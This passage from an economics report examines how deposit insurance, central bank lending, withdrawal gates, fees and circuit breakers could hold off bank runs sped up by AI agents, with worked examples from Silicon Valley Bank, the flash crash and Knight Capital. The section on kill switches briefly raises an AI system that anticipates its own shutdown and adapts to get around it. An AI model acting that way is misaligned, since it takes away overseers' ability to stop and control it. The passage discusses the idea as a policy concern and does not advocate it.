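### What Congress has passed and what it has not

In March 2026, members of both houses of Congress introduced four deposit insurance bills, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Lawmakers introduce deposit insurance reform bills* (2026). One of them, the U.S. Senate's *Main Street Depositor Protection Act* (2026), would let the FDIC add up to $5 million of coverage for payment accounts that earn no interest. The bill excludes the largest, globally important banks.

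Earlier versions had a cap of $20 million, then $10 million. American Banker's *House gives deposit insurance reform another try* reports that many small banks feared higher insurance fees, while the largest banks objected to paying for cover they would not receive. A separate House bill would bring back a programme from the 2008 crisis that can insure such accounts without limit.

A $5 million cap would protect the payroll of many start-ups, but the average withdrawal request at Signature Bank in March 2023 was for $11.6 million. A depositor with that much would still have more than half of it uninsured. The cap would also apply only to accounts that pay no interest, so an AI agent that moved a company's idle $3 million into an account paying 4% would leave most of that money uninsured.

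In a House debate that May, one member was still urging colleagues to pass comprehensive reform "without further delay" (Congressional Record, 2026). The general deposit insurance limit remained $250,000 in September.

Congress did pass a narrower measure in the 21st Century ROAD to Housing Act, which became law on 11 July 2026 without the president's signature, according to Miller (2026). The measure makes it easier for banks to use reciprocal deposits, which S&P Global describes as a way to insure more than $250,000 by placing a customer's money with other banks. A bank might divide a company's $2 million among eight banks and receive the same amount of their customers' money in return. The company deals with one bank, and all of its money is insured.

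Regulators treat reciprocal deposits above a certain amount as brokered, a label for money they consider less stable. According to Cooley's *Key Financial Services Provisions in the ROAD to Housing Act*, the act raises that amount from 20% of a bank's liabilities to 50% of the first $1 billion, 40% of the next $9 billion and 30% of the rest, up to about $96 billion. For a bank with $5 billion of liabilities, it rises from $1 billion to $2.1 billion. The change takes effect on 7 January 2027, according to the law firm Holland & Knight (2026).

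This should help medium-sized companies more than the largest depositors. Silicon Valley Bank's ten largest depositors held $1.3 billion each on average. Fully insuring a deposit of that size this way would take 5,200 banks, more than the United States has. *Congress has leveled the deposit playing field for community banks* (Ludwig, 2026) argued that the new provisions should lead to wider depositor protection, not replace it.

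### The moral hazard objection

Moral hazard is the incentive to take more risk when somebody else will bear the losses. Suppose the invented bank, with $8 million of equity, can make a bet that has an equal chance of gaining $10 million or losing $14 million. The bet loses $2 million on average. But the owners end up with either $18 million or nothing, an average of $9 million, which is $1 million more than they started with. The insurer has to cover a $6 million shortfall half the time, which costs it $3 million on average. Uninsured depositors who learned of the bet might leave or demand more interest, but insured depositors have no reason to do either.

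Supporters of these arrangements usually accept this problem and propose other ways to control it. Insurers can charge risky banks higher fees, and regulators can require banks to have more equity and to issue long-term debt. Holders of that debt have a reason to monitor the bank because they lose money if it fails, but they cannot run on it because they cannot withdraw early.

Fees are a weak restraint if they do not rise enough with risk. In June 2026, the FDIC proposed cutting deposit insurance fees because its fund was healthy, according to *FDIC proposes slim resolution plans, lower insurance fees* (Sanneh, 2026). A general cut does not necessarily narrow the gap between what safe and risky banks pay. But a healthy fund does not show that fees reflect risk accurately, since the fund can grow for years between large failures.

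Another reply is that depositors monitor banks poorly. Historically, many insolvent banks stayed open because depositors were not paying attention, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers mostly left long after its losses became visible. The FDIC also argued that checking a bank's health takes too much time and expertise for small depositors. AI agents could change that, since they can read a bank's accounts with almost no effort. If they moved money gradually as a bank grew riskier, they would impose the discipline that opponents of wider insurance want. But if they all waited for the same bad headline before moving it, they would cause a run.

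The case for guaranteeing payment accounts looks stronger than the case for guaranteeing all accounts. A company that needs its money for Friday's payroll gains little from its bank's risk-taking and can do little to prevent it.

### Lending against assets valued in advance

Mervyn King, who was governor of the Bank of England from 2003 to 2013, wanted central banks to become a "pawnbroker for all seasons". CAIA, an association of investment professionals, explains that a pawnbroker will lend to almost anyone who pledges something valuable enough, for example $25 against a gold watch.

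Positive Money's *Mervyn King's "Pawnbroker for All Seasons" Explained* (2016) sets out the steps. A bank pledges assets to the central bank well before any crisis. The central bank inspects them and sets a haircut, or safety margin, for each type. The bank may then owe no more in deposits and debts due within a year than its cash and the discounted assets add up to:

$$R\le C+\sum_i(1-h_i)A_i.$$

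Here $R$ is the bank's runnable liabilities, meaning money its creditors could withdraw or refuse to renew at short notice. $C$ is its cash, and $h_i$ is the haircut on assets of type $i$ worth $A_i$. In King's example, a bank's $100 million of assets are worth $71 million after haircuts, so it may have at most $71 million of short-term funding.

After the 2023 failures, the Group of Thirty, a body of senior central bankers, financiers and economists, proposed a milder version in *Bank Failures and Contagion* (2024). This version would not count insured deposits, swap liabilities or debt with more than a year to maturity as runnable. King's rule does count insured deposits. It would replace deposit insurance and existing liquidity requirements, and would cover nonbank financial firms as well as banks.

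Suppose $40 million of the invented bank's deposits are insured and $52 million are not, and the central bank applies a 30% haircut to its loans. The bank can then raise $73 million, which is $10 million plus 70% of $90 million. The table compares the two proposals with a rule that requires cash for all uninsured deposits.

| Rule | Must cover | Can raise | Change needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group of Thirty | $52 million | $73 million | None |
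| King | $92 million | $73 million | Replace $19 million of deposits with long-term funding |
| Cash for uninsured deposits | $52 million | $10 million | Cut loans from $90 million to $48 million |

Under the Group of Thirty's rule, the bank could meet withdrawals of all $52 million in one minute by paying out its cash and borrowing the other $42 million against $60 million of its loans. It would not have to sell anything, so it would keep its equity, less the interest on what it borrowed. This works only if the central bank has already committed to lend. If a committee still has to approve the lending, most of the old delay would remain, which is why some proposals would have software trigger it.

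### What the rule costs borrowers

King's rule would be expensive for this bank. If long-term funding costs two percentage points more than deposits, $19 million of it would add $380,000 a year to the bank's costs, about a third of the $1.1 million profit in the earlier example. If investors refused to provide that funding, the bank would have to turn about $63 million of its loans into cash to cover the $19 million gap, because each dollar moved raises the total by only 30 cents. That would leave it with $27 million in loans.

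The haircut also affects the cost of new lending. Positive Money gives the example of banks that issue £10 billion of mortgages and fund them with new deposits. With a 10% haircut, they must convert £1 billion of deposits into funding that lasts more than a year. A 50% haircut raises that to £5 billion, which would probably make mortgages more expensive. The Group of Thirty expected King's version to produce a safer but "almost certainly much smaller" banking system.

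The Group of Thirty checked its own version against the accounts of 981 American banks at the end of 2022. Before haircuts, the median bank with over $50 billion of assets had runnable liabilities equal to 45% of its cash and potential collateral, compared with 33% for the median smaller bank. Silicon Valley Bank was the only one of the 37 midsized banks with too little cash and potential collateral to cover its runnable liabilities. After haircuts, two to five of the 13 largest banks fell short. When securities already pledged elsewhere were also excluded, about five midsized banks and 30 of the 931 smaller ones fell short too.

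The Group of Thirty concludes that the rule would constrain only a few banks, which is fair for small banks but optimistic for large ones, since five of the 13 fell short. Many more midsized banks fell short when the calculation also excluded loans already pledged to other lenders, which a bank cannot pledge again. Large banks also need collateral for their derivatives business. Giving banks several years to adjust would reduce the proposal's cost but not make it negligible.

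### Thirty days of withdrawals in one

Existing rules require large banks to prepare for withdrawals. The Liquidity Coverage Ratio, an international standard agreed after the 2008 crisis, requires a bank to hold enough cash and easily sold securities to cover 30 days of stress. Regulators assume depositors will withdraw a fixed percentage of each kind of deposit in that time.

| Kind of deposit | Assumed to leave within 30 days |
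|---|---|
| Insured household deposits classed as stable | 3–5% |
| Other household deposits | 10% or more |
| Uninsured company deposits used for payments and cash management | 25% |
| Other uninsured deposits of non-financial companies | 40% |
| Other deposits of financial firms | 100% |

Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw 25% of its deposits on Thursday 9 March 2023, and the bank expected requests for another 60% on Friday. According to the Group of Thirty, First Republic lost $25 billion that Friday, which was about 14% of its deposits at the end of 2022.

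BIS's *An integrated approach to a safer and more resilient banking system* points out that Silicon Valley Bank was not subject to the ratio. If the bank had held liquid assets worth 25% of its deposits, they would have run out on Thursday. With 40%, they would have lasted about two hours into Friday, if the withdrawal requests expected that day had arrived evenly over eight hours. The ratio would have given the bank some extra time, but much less than 30 days.

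In October 2024, the Basel Committee, which sets the standard, published a new analysis of these outflows that included risks the ratio does not explicitly cover, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee publishes G20 progress report on the 2023 banking turmoil* (2024). Regulators could raise the percentages, but raising them enough to match the worst days of 2023 would leave banks with few loans. Pledged loans are a cheaper way to cover an extreme run, although they do not count towards the ratio.

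For that to work, a bank must be ready to borrow. American regulators updated their guidance in July 2023 to tell banks to set up borrowing arrangements and have collateral available, but guidance is weaker than a requirement. *Navigating liquidity stress*, a publication of the Bank for International Settlements, suggests that central banks could require tests with every kind of eligible asset, and also considers making banks pledge assets in advance. Silicon Valley Bank did not test its capacity to borrow from the Federal Reserve in 2022, and it tried and failed to move collateral on its last day.

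Banks also avoid the discount window because borrowing there has long looked like a sign of weakness. If every bank had to pledge assets, pledging would no longer reveal anything about a particular bank. Taking out a loan still might, and an agent that treated the loan as bad news could withdraw deposits in response to a measure meant to reassure depositors.

Central banks' opening hours are another weak point. Instant payments can drain a bank's cash at the weekend, and the collateral it has pledged helps only if the central bank can lend then. The Group of Thirty suggested that central banks may need to operate around the clock.

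### Insolvent banks and runs elsewhere

A loan arranged in advance can make a run on an insolvent bank more expensive for the insurer. If the invented bank's borrowers will repay only $80 million, the bank is $2 million short of what it owes depositors. If supervisors close it before anyone withdraws, uninsured depositors lose about $1.1 million and the insurer loses $0.9 million. If the bank instead borrows $42 million from the central bank and the uninsured depositors withdraw before it closes, the insurer loses the whole $2 million.

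The central bank is protected because the loans pledged to it are worth more than it lent, but lending in advance does not remove the need to find weak banks early and close them. It can give supervisors time to do so, as First Republic's borrowing did, but fast AI agents can use the same time to withdraw their owners' deposits.

Insurance and central bank lending also cover only some of the places where people keep money. Holders of the digital token USDC had no deposit insurance when they rushed to sell in March 2023. *BWC Financial Stability Team Releases New Brief on Global Liquidity*, from the Bretton Woods Committee, calls for giving regulated non-bank firms more access to emergency liquidity. That could prevent some runs, but it would extend moral hazard to firms that face lighter rules than banks. Stricter rules for banks alone could push more money towards those firms, and AI agents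 looking for higher interest could move it there quickly.

### Whether depositors believe the promise

Depositors have to believe a guarantee before the run starts. Suppose a depositor would lose 20 cents on the dollar if the bank failed, and thinks officials would cover the loss with probability $p$. The expected loss from a failure is then $0.20(1-p)$. With $g$ at 0.05, the cutoff is 80% if the depositor expects no help, 67% if help is 50% likely and 29% if it is 90% likely. A vague hint of rescue therefore lowers the cutoff much less than a firm guarantee does.

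The FDIC's guarantee is highly credible because it has fully protected insured deposits since 1933. Private deposit insurance has a spottier record, which sceptics point to in response to a plan by a group of community banks to insure balances above $250,000 (Wack, 2026, *Private-sector deposit insurance is reemerging. Can it work?*). In 1985, a private fund in Ohio collapsed after one large savings bank failed. Depositors ran on other institutions the fund insured, and the governor temporarily closed about 70 institutions.

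Central bank loans raise a similar doubt, because the central bank could increase its haircuts in a crisis. The invented bank can cover its $52 million of uninsured deposits as long as the haircut on its loans stays below about 53%. Agents that expected a higher haircut would have a reason to withdraw before the increase. Fixing haircuts in advance would remove this doubt but leave the central bank with more risk if loan values collapsed.

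### Whether an agent knows its owner is insured

An insured depositor's agent must also recognise that the money is safe, which is harder than comparing a balance with the $250,000 insurance limit. If someone has $200,000 in one account and $100,000 in another at the same bank, under the same ownership category, $50,000 is uninsured. An agent that can see only one account would miss this. Conversely, the agent of a company with $2 million in reciprocal deposits might see one large balance and withdraw it, even though every dollar is insured. Higher limits for certain accounts at certain banks would make coverage even harder to judge.

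An agent that gets this right might still withdraw the money. Suppose a bank failure would cost an insured depositor a tenth of a cent per dollar, for the inconvenience of a weekend without access, and staying at a surviving bank is worth five cents per dollar. The cutoff is then 2%. But if an agent can find an equally good account elsewhere and move the money without effort, staying may be worth only a tenth of a cent, and the cutoff rises to 50%. Insurance prevents runs partly because moving money is a nuisance, and agents remove much of that nuisance.

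Faster runs make quick access to insured money more important. The Group of Thirty says insured depositors stay calm partly because the FDIC usually moves their accounts to another bank over a weekend. To do that, the FDIC has to know which balances are insured. Since 2016, a rule has required banks with at least two million accounts to build systems that can work this out within 24 hours of failure. The FDIC now proposes to drop the rule and do the calculation itself, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Federal Register Watch* (2026), and is taking comments until 4 January 2027. Depositors would lose nothing from the change if the FDIC's systems are as fast as the banks', but if they are slower, even a fully insured customer's AI agent would have more reason to move the money early.

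## Automatic pauses in trading and withdrawals

A bank with too few insured deposits and too little pledged collateral can still defend itself against a run by suspending withdrawals. Software can do this in a fraction of a second, before anyone has worked out what is going wrong. Exchanges already rely on automatic pauses because trading long ago became too fast for people to supervise each order.

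### Five seconds and 45 minutes

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within 36 minutes, in what became known as the flash crash. According to the official report, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-mini contracts at 2:32 p.m. The contracts track the S&P 500 share index and were worth about $4.1 billion in total. The company's program aimed to make up 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. It therefore sold faster as the market became busier, and volume during the crash ran at nearly eight times its earlier pace.

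By 2:45:28, the contract had fallen 5.1%, and standing orders to buy had dropped to less than 1% of their level at the start of the day. The exchange's software then paused trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and it rose 6.4% over the next 23 minutes.

The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee's *Minutes of May 24, 2010 Meeting* (2010) describe software that pauses trading for five seconds when a chain of automatic sell orders is about to push the price down by more than six index points. During the pause, traders can send in orders, but the exchange carries out none of them. The exchange reopens trading if the next trade would take place within six points, and otherwise waits another five seconds. On 6 May, trading reopened after one pause.

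CME Group, which owns the exchange, testified that the share market had moved almost in step with the contract until the pause, then kept falling because it had no such mechanism. CME had an interest in praising its own product, but the timing supports its account. The mutual fund's program had also sold only about 35,000 of its 75,000 contracts by then, so the end of its selling cannot explain the price recovery. In the share market, more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier, some of them for a penny a share. The exchanges later cancelled the trades with the most extreme prices.

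In June 2010, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American share markets, extended the idea to individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), the new circuit breakers required every exchange to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. From 2013, exchanges replaced this rule with price bands, which block trades at prices too far from recent ones.

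The five-second pause was long enough because nothing had happened to the companies in the index. The market was short of buyers, and the buyers' programs needed only a moment to respond. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reported that the official advisory committee on the crash thought the pause had worked well but might be too short after major news.

Knight Capital, a brokerage that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had no automatic stop when its software failed on 1 August 2012. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the failure to a technician who copied new code to seven of eight servers. The eighth still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally counted the shares it had traded and stopped when a customer's order was complete, but Knight had disconnected the counter in 2005 and had not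 tested the function since.

The new code reused the switch that had turned on the old function. When the market opened, the eighth server began filling customers' orders over and over. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 orders in about 45 minutes. It was left with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

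Knight's staff were on the loop, since they could watch the system and stop it. Before the market opened, the system had sent them 97 emails that named the old function, but these were not designed as alerts and nobody acted on them. After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building up. Their monitoring screen did not show the limits, issued no warnings and fell behind when trading was heavy. Staff tried to find the fault while the system kept trading. In one attempted repair, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers then started to malfunction too. According to the SEC, Knight had given its technicians no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system.

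The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block orders. If the position had grown at a steady rate, it would have passed $2 million in about one second. An automatic stop at that point would not have required anyone to identify the fault first.

A bank can also pause withdrawals automatically, but this would help less than a pause in trading. When trading stops, a lower price can attract buyers, whose money ends the crash. Deposits have no price that can fall to attract buyers. A pause in withdrawals keeps money from leaving but brings none in, so it helps only if depositors change their minds or officials use the time to intervene.

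### Why the threat of stopping can be enough

In theory, a bank can end a self-fulfilling panic just by promising to stop paying. Diamond and Dybvig add one line to the deposit contract: after a share $\hat f$ of deposits has left, nobody else can withdraw early. The promise works if

$$t\le \hat f\le\frac{R-r_1}{r_1(R-1)},$$

where $t$ is the share of depositors who really need their money early, $r_1$ is what the bank pays them and $R$ is what the investment pays if the bank holds it to the end.

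In the earlier example with 100 depositors, $t$ is 25%, $r_1$ is 1.1 and $R$ is 1.5, so the bank can set its limit anywhere between 25% and about 73%. Suppose it chooses 40%. However many people queue, the bank pays out at most 44 and keeps at least 56 invested. If it pays out the full 44, the remaining 56 grows to 84, or 1.40 for each of the 60 who remain. Anyone able to wait does better with 1.40 than with 1.1, whatever the others do, so only the 25 who need money withdraw and the bank never has to use its limit.

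The promise is less attractive if a run happens anyway. If all 100 depositors rush to the bank in random order, 40 get paid. On average, those 40 include only ten of the 25 who need the money, and the other 15 go without.

The same harm can occur without a panic when the bank does not know how many people will need their money. If 50 people need it in a given year, a limit of 40 withdrawals shuts out ten of them. A higher limit would spare them, but the 73% ceiling still applies. The ceiling is usually lower for real banks, because the model assumes that a bank can end its investment early and recover the full amount. In the earlier example with hurried loan sales, leaving money in the bank is no longer the better choice after 48 withdrawals.

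Diamond and Dybvig conclude that letting banks suspend withdrawals generally improves on plain deposits, but that deposit insurance does better because it prevents runs without refusing anyone's withdrawal. American history before deposit insurance fits this fairly well. Suspensions cut runs short, but they were unpopular enough that people demanded reform. Diamond and Dybvig also cite Milton Friedman and Anna Schwartz's claim that the new Federal Reserve may have made the runs of the 1930s worse by discouraging banks from suspending withdrawals early. The week-long national closure that followed was harsher than any earlier suspension.

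### Whether officials would go through with it

A promise to stop withdrawals during a run prevents one only if depositors believe it. *Commitment and Equilibrium Bank Runs* (Ennis and Keister, 2007) argues that depositors may have good reason not to. Once a run has started, officials know that some of the people still waiting need their money that day. A complete stop would leave those people with nothing, so humane officials keep paying, but in smaller amounts.

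This kindness can cause the run. Suppose, for example, that 100 people deposit 1 each, half of them will need their money early, and the investment returns only 1.1 for each 1 invested. The bank pays 1.04 to those who leave early, and those who wait can expect 1.056.

Suppose the first 50 people in line all withdraw, although only 25 of them need to. Fifty withdrawals is the normal number, so the bank sees no sign of a run until the 51st person arrives. It has 48 left. If it then stops all withdrawals, the 48 grows to 52.8, or 1.056 for each of the other 50 depositors. Someone who could wait would therefore gain nothing by rushing to the front to withdraw 1.04.

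But 25 of those 50 need money now. If the officials scale the original contract's payments down to fit what is left, they pay each of these 25 about 1.00. The last 25 depositors then get 1.014 at the end, less than the 1.04 they could have had by running. Anyone who expects the officials to relent and others near the front to run therefore does better by running too.

Ennis and Keister prove that such runs can occur when depositors dislike risk strongly enough. A reduced payment may end the run, as it would here, or the run may continue until officials cut payments again. In some cases nearly everyone withdraws. Their real example is Argentina in late 2001, where the government announced a suspension after a run but let each depositor withdraw a fixed amount each week. Some people obtained court orders that released all their money. A substantial share of deposits left the banks after the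 suspension began.

An automatic stop can solve this problem only if the law prevents people from overriding it. If a minister, a judge or the bank's own board can restart payments, depositors will wonder whether they would, and the pressure from unpaid workers will be the same as before.

### Leaving before the gate closes

A believable stop has a different weakness, because the possibility of one can start a run that would not otherwise happen, as Cipriani, Martin and colleagues (2014) show in *Gates, Fees, and Preemptive Runs*. They were thinking of money market funds, which invest in short-term debt and let investors withdraw on any day. The SEC had proposed letting these funds charge a fee on withdrawals, or block them with a "gate", when they ran short of liquid assets.

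The model has three dates after the initial deposit, which can stand for Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday. Suppose 100 people put $1 each into a fund. Twenty will need their money on Monday, 30 on Tuesday and 50 on Wednesday, but people in the last two groups do not learn which group they are in until Tuesday. The fund keeps $50 in cash and puts $50 into an investment that matures on Wednesday. If the fund sells the investment early, it gets 80 cents on the dollar.

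On Monday, a fifth of the investors hear that the investment is in doubt. It will pay either $1.05 or 90 cents, and they will find out which on Tuesday. Should they withdraw their money at once?

If the fund cannot restrict withdrawals, the investors who will learn Tuesday's news should wait for it. If the news is bad, they can still get their full dollar, because there are few enough of them that the fund can pay them all by selling some of its investment. If the news is good, those who don't need the money on Tuesday can stay and earn $1.05.

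A gate that closes when the cash runs out changes the answer, because it gives investors a reason to leave on Monday. On a bad Tuesday, the 30 people who need money and ten informed investors who do not would ask for $40, and the fund would have $30. One in four would have to wait until Wednesday and take 90 cents, which would be too late for some of them to pay their bills.

The table uses Cipriani and colleagues' equations with these invented figures. It assumes that money arriving a day late is worth 10% less to someone who needed it on Tuesday.

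| Rule | Informed investors leave on Monday if the chance of good news is below |
|---|---|
| No restriction | They never leave early |
| Gate once the cash runs out | 54% |
| 2% fee once the cash runs out | 14% |
| 1% fee once the cash runs out | 8% |
| 1% fee on every withdrawal before Wednesday, from the start | They never leave early |

Cipriani and colleagues prove that a fee of any size can cause a pre-emptive run if the news is bad enough. The figures show that the risk depends heavily on the size of the fee. With a 1% fee, investors would leave early only if bad news were almost certain, whereas a gate would make them leave early even if good news were slightly more likely than bad.

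Investors who leave early also hurt people who have heard nothing. In the example, 16 informed investors leave on Monday, along with the 20 who need their money. That leaves $14 for the 24 uninformed people who will need theirs on Tuesday. The gate would shut out ten of them even if the investment turned out well.

Cipriani and colleagues show that a fund may not be able to avoid this problem by promising never to use its gate, because investors may not believe the promise. In this example, closing the gate on a bad Tuesday is the best choice for the fund's own investors, because it avoids selling at 80 cents. The fund would not consider the harm to other funds, whose investors might also panic. Cipriani and colleagues think this may explain why individual American banks have had no legal right to suspend withdrawals, although many did so in past crises.

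Ennis and Keister's depositors run because they think officials will be too lenient about stopping withdrawals, while these investors run because they think the fund will restrict them. The two groups face different risks. A complete stop reassures depositors who trust the bank's assets and can wait for their money, but it frightens those who doubt the assets or may need the money tomorrow. Uninsured companies with payrolls to meet often have both worries.

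### Two tests outside the model

The SEC adopted its rule in July 2014, three months after Cipriani and colleagues' warning. If a fund's weekly liquid assets, meaning those it could turn into cash within about a week, fell below 30% of its total assets, its board could charge a fee of up to 2% on withdrawals or block them for up to ten business days. The rule covered prime funds, which lend to companies and banks, but government funds were exempt unless they chose to adopt it. Each fund had to publish its liquid share every day, so investors could see how close it was to the 30% limit.

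In March 2020, as the pandemic spread, investors withdrew within two weeks about 30% of the money in institutional prime funds open to the public. Funds whose liquid share was closer to the 30% limit lost more, as the theory predicts. The limit discouraged some managers from using the liquid assets they held for emergencies, and they sold longer-term assets in a falling market to keep their liquid share up. Hardly any fund fell below 30%, and none imposed a gate or a fee. The Federal Reserve ended the run by lending to banks that bought the funds' assets.

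This is good evidence that investors watched the limit, but weaker evidence that it caused the run. A fund with few liquid assets is also more likely to have to sell at a loss, so investors had reason to leave it first under any rules. Prime funds had already suffered a severe run in September 2008, when there was no such limit. Cipriani and colleagues report that the worst-hit institutional funds lost around 60% of their shares in the week after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

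In July 2023, the SEC removed money market funds' power to suspend withdrawals, except when winding up, and stopped tying withdrawal fees to a fund's share of weekly liquid assets. Institutional prime funds must now charge a fee on any day when net withdrawals exceed 5% of their assets, unless the cost of meeting those withdrawals is negligible. The fee reflects what it would cost to sell a slice of the fund's assets. Everyone who withdraws that day pays it, so investors can't avoid it by withdrawing earlier in the day, though they can by withdrawing the day before. The SEC also raised the minimum share of weekly liquid assets from 30% to 50%.

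China's share market, where a circuit breaker took effect at the start of 2016, provides a faster test. A 5% move in the main index of large companies stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move closed the market for the day. On 4 January, the first trading day, the index fell 5%, and its loss reached 7% within minutes of trading resuming. On 7 January, the index was down 5% before 9:45 a.m. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about two minutes, and the market closed less than half an hour after it had opened. The regulator suspended the rule that evening.

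Investors had other reasons to sell that week. The currency was weakening, and a ban on sales by large shareholders was about to expire. But the rush to sell after each reopening, which traders call the magnet effect, is hard to explain by news alone. A further fall of only two percentage points would shut the market for the day, so anyone who might need to sell had to do it at once.

American exchanges have a similar rule with wider gaps. They stop trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 falls 7% and again at 13%, and close for the day at 20%. The first limit stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the market never reached the second. So a published limit does not always pull prices towards it. The distance to the next limit and the length of the stop it triggers probably matter more than whether a limit exists.

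### What an agent can do with a published limit

An AI agent could time its exit from a fund much better than most investors did in 2020. Suppose a fund has $100 million in assets, including $40 million in liquid assets, and may close a gate when the liquid share falls below 30%. If it pays withdrawals out of liquid assets, it reaches that limit after investors have withdrawn $14.3 million. An agent told to leave at 32% would act after they have withdrawn $11.8 million.

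That leaves room for only $2.5 million more in withdrawals before the gate can close. If several large investors have chosen 32%, they won't be able to withdraw most of their money, so a careful owner chooses 33%, which gives others a reason to choose 34%. Similarly, He and Xiong's lenders each demanded a larger safety margin because the others did. Here, agents can end up leaving as soon as the liquid share starts to fall, when the fund is still far from its limit.

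In *AI and financial stability*, a presentation to bank supervision researchers, Daníelsson (2025) warns that faster private responses tend to synchronise around shared signals and thresholds. A published limit is such a threshold, even for agents built on different models. Two agents that disagree about a fund's investments can still both try to withdraw before the fund reaches the 30% limit.

Agents would also increase the number of investors who hear bad news early. Cipriani and colleagues assume in their model that few do. In the example, if more than 37.5% of investors knew on Monday, a pre-emptive run would use up all the cash that day, and the gate would close before anybody learned whether the investment was sound.

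One possible answer is to publish the rule but not the running total of withdrawals. Depositors would know that the bank will stop paying before it has to sell loans, which reassures those who can wait, but they could not see how close the bank was to that point. This would probably help with people who check once a day. An AI agent might still work out the total from slow payments, the bank's borrowing costs or a test transfer, and a suspicious owner could tell it to withdraw the money whenever it was unsure. Hiding the total also makes it easier for officials to change the limit without anyone noticing, which brings back the problem Ennis and Keister identified.

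### Gates, fees, delays and caps

The main choice is whether restrictions start when trouble does or always apply. The table compares four restrictions on the invented bank, which has $10 million in cash, $90 million in good loans and $92 million in deposits. Depositors try to withdraw $2 million a minute, and loans sold in a hurry fetch 80 cents on the dollar. Without any restriction, the bank is insolvent after 21 minutes.

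| Measure | Effect on the bank | Reason to leave early | Who pays for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate when the cash runs out | Payments stop after five minutes, with every loan intact | Strong, since only the first $10 million gets out | Anyone with a bill due during the stop |
| Fee that starts when the cash runs out | Protects those who stay only if it is about 20% | Strong, because the fee has to be so large | Those who cannot wait |
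| One-day delay on every large transfer | No large sum leaves for a day | Weak, if the bank treats all requests made that day alike | Every company that needs to pay quickly, in normal times too |
| Daily cap of 10% of each uninsured balance | If these balances total $52 million, the cash lasts nearly two days | Moderate, since getting everything out takes ten days | Companies with large irregular payments |

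The gate protects the bank, which would still own $90 million of good loans even if agents sent every withdrawal order in the first minute. But it harms depositors, and also other banks, whose customers wonder whether their own bank's gate will close. A gate therefore makes most sense for a bank that officials were going to close anyway. Officials stopped withdrawals in a similar way when they closed Silicon Valley Bank on the Friday morning, although people made that decision instead of software.

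Fees suit money market funds much better than banks. A fund that can sell its assets for 99 cents on the dollar needs a fee of only about 1% to make leavers cover the cost of paying them. A bank whose loans sell for 80 cents on the dollar needs a 20% fee. It then sells $1 of loans to pay a leaver 80 cents, which leaves everyone else no worse off. But a deposit that may lose a fifth of its value overnight is not much use as money. Raising the fee gradually would make each increase smaller, but each one would give agents a reason to withdraw before the next.

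Delays and caps that apply every day avoid most of this problem because agents cannot get out before a rule that is already in force. A delay can also remove the reward for speed. If the bank collects all large requests made during a day and gives each the same share of the available cash, an agent that acts in the first second does no better than a treasurer who acts later that day. Similarly, Kirilenko and colleagues want exchanges to pause briefly and then reopen with an auction, so that traders all get one price instead of racing to trade ahead of each other.

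These rules are a continuing inconvenience, however, and would drive customers away from any bank that adopted them alone. They could also make depositors more nervous, since a company that needs ten days to withdraw its balance will want to start sooner than one that needs ten minutes. He and Xiong found that attempts to gain time can backfire when asset values are volatile enough.

A one-day delay for large, unusual transfers by uninsured depositors looks like the best compromise. It would not affect households or ordinary bills, and it would give people more than a day to intervene instead of 21 minutes. Payroll and payments to regular suppliers could go through immediately, although agents would then have a reason to disguise other transfers as bills. The delay would have to cover every bank and money market funds, or careful depositors would keep their money wherever it didn't apply.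 Nobody has tested such a rule on AI depositors.

### Market-wide breakers and kill switches

In *Agents of change*, a speech at a European Central Bank forum in June 2026, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, asked as a question for research whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" (Breeden, 2026). These would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. The Bank is running simulations with Germany's central bank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements to find out which features of AI agents make them herd.

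Breeden was speaking about trading, where firms still used autonomous AI mostly for low-risk tasks such as research. Breeden also thought that relying on a human in the loop for everything agents do was unlikely to be realistic, and this applies to deposits as well. If people cannot approve each transfer, officials need some way to stop many transfers at once.

A circuit breaker stops trading in a market for everyone, and can do so before anyone knows what went wrong. The five-second pause in 2010 worked this way. A kill switch turns off a particular piece of software, so somebody has to identify that software first. Knight's staff could not do that within 45 minutes, even though the faulty program was their own.

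Daníelsson, an economist at the London School of Economics, doubts that officials could simply switch AI systems off, and gives several reasons:

- **Dependence.** Financial firms may come to need AI for their ordinary work, so turning it off could cause more disruption than leaving it on.
- **Many systems at once.** The trouble may come from several AIs interacting across different institutions, none of which is faulty by itself.
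- **Anticipation.** An AI may expect the shutdown and adapt to it.

The presentation gives little evidence for these points, and they are not equally strong. A firm that depends on a system can still shut it down, but doing so does more harm. Knight's order system handled at least 1% of American share trading, yet disconnecting it would clearly have cost less than losing $10 million a minute. The choice would be harder for a bank whose AI also checked payments for fraud, since turning it off could leave the bank unable to pay anyone safely.

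Having many systems to deal with is a bigger problem for deposits. In a run, every agent may be doing what its owner asked, so there is no faulty model to find. Officials would have to turn off all depositors' agents, which run on many companies' computers in many countries. Stopping payments at the bank would be far easier.

A switch that let officials disable AI agents would act as another gate on withdrawals. An agent that expects officials to use it once a bank has lost a tenth of its deposits has the same reason to withdraw early as the investors Cipriani and colleagues describe. This doesn't require the agent to resist its makers.

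Even a perfect kill switch would only slow a run to human speed, and Silicon Valley Bank's customers asked to withdraw $42 billion in one day without AI agents. Depositors could still move their money themselves through the bank's app, and news that officials had disabled every agent would give them a reason to do so.

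## Automated responses by central banks and supervisors

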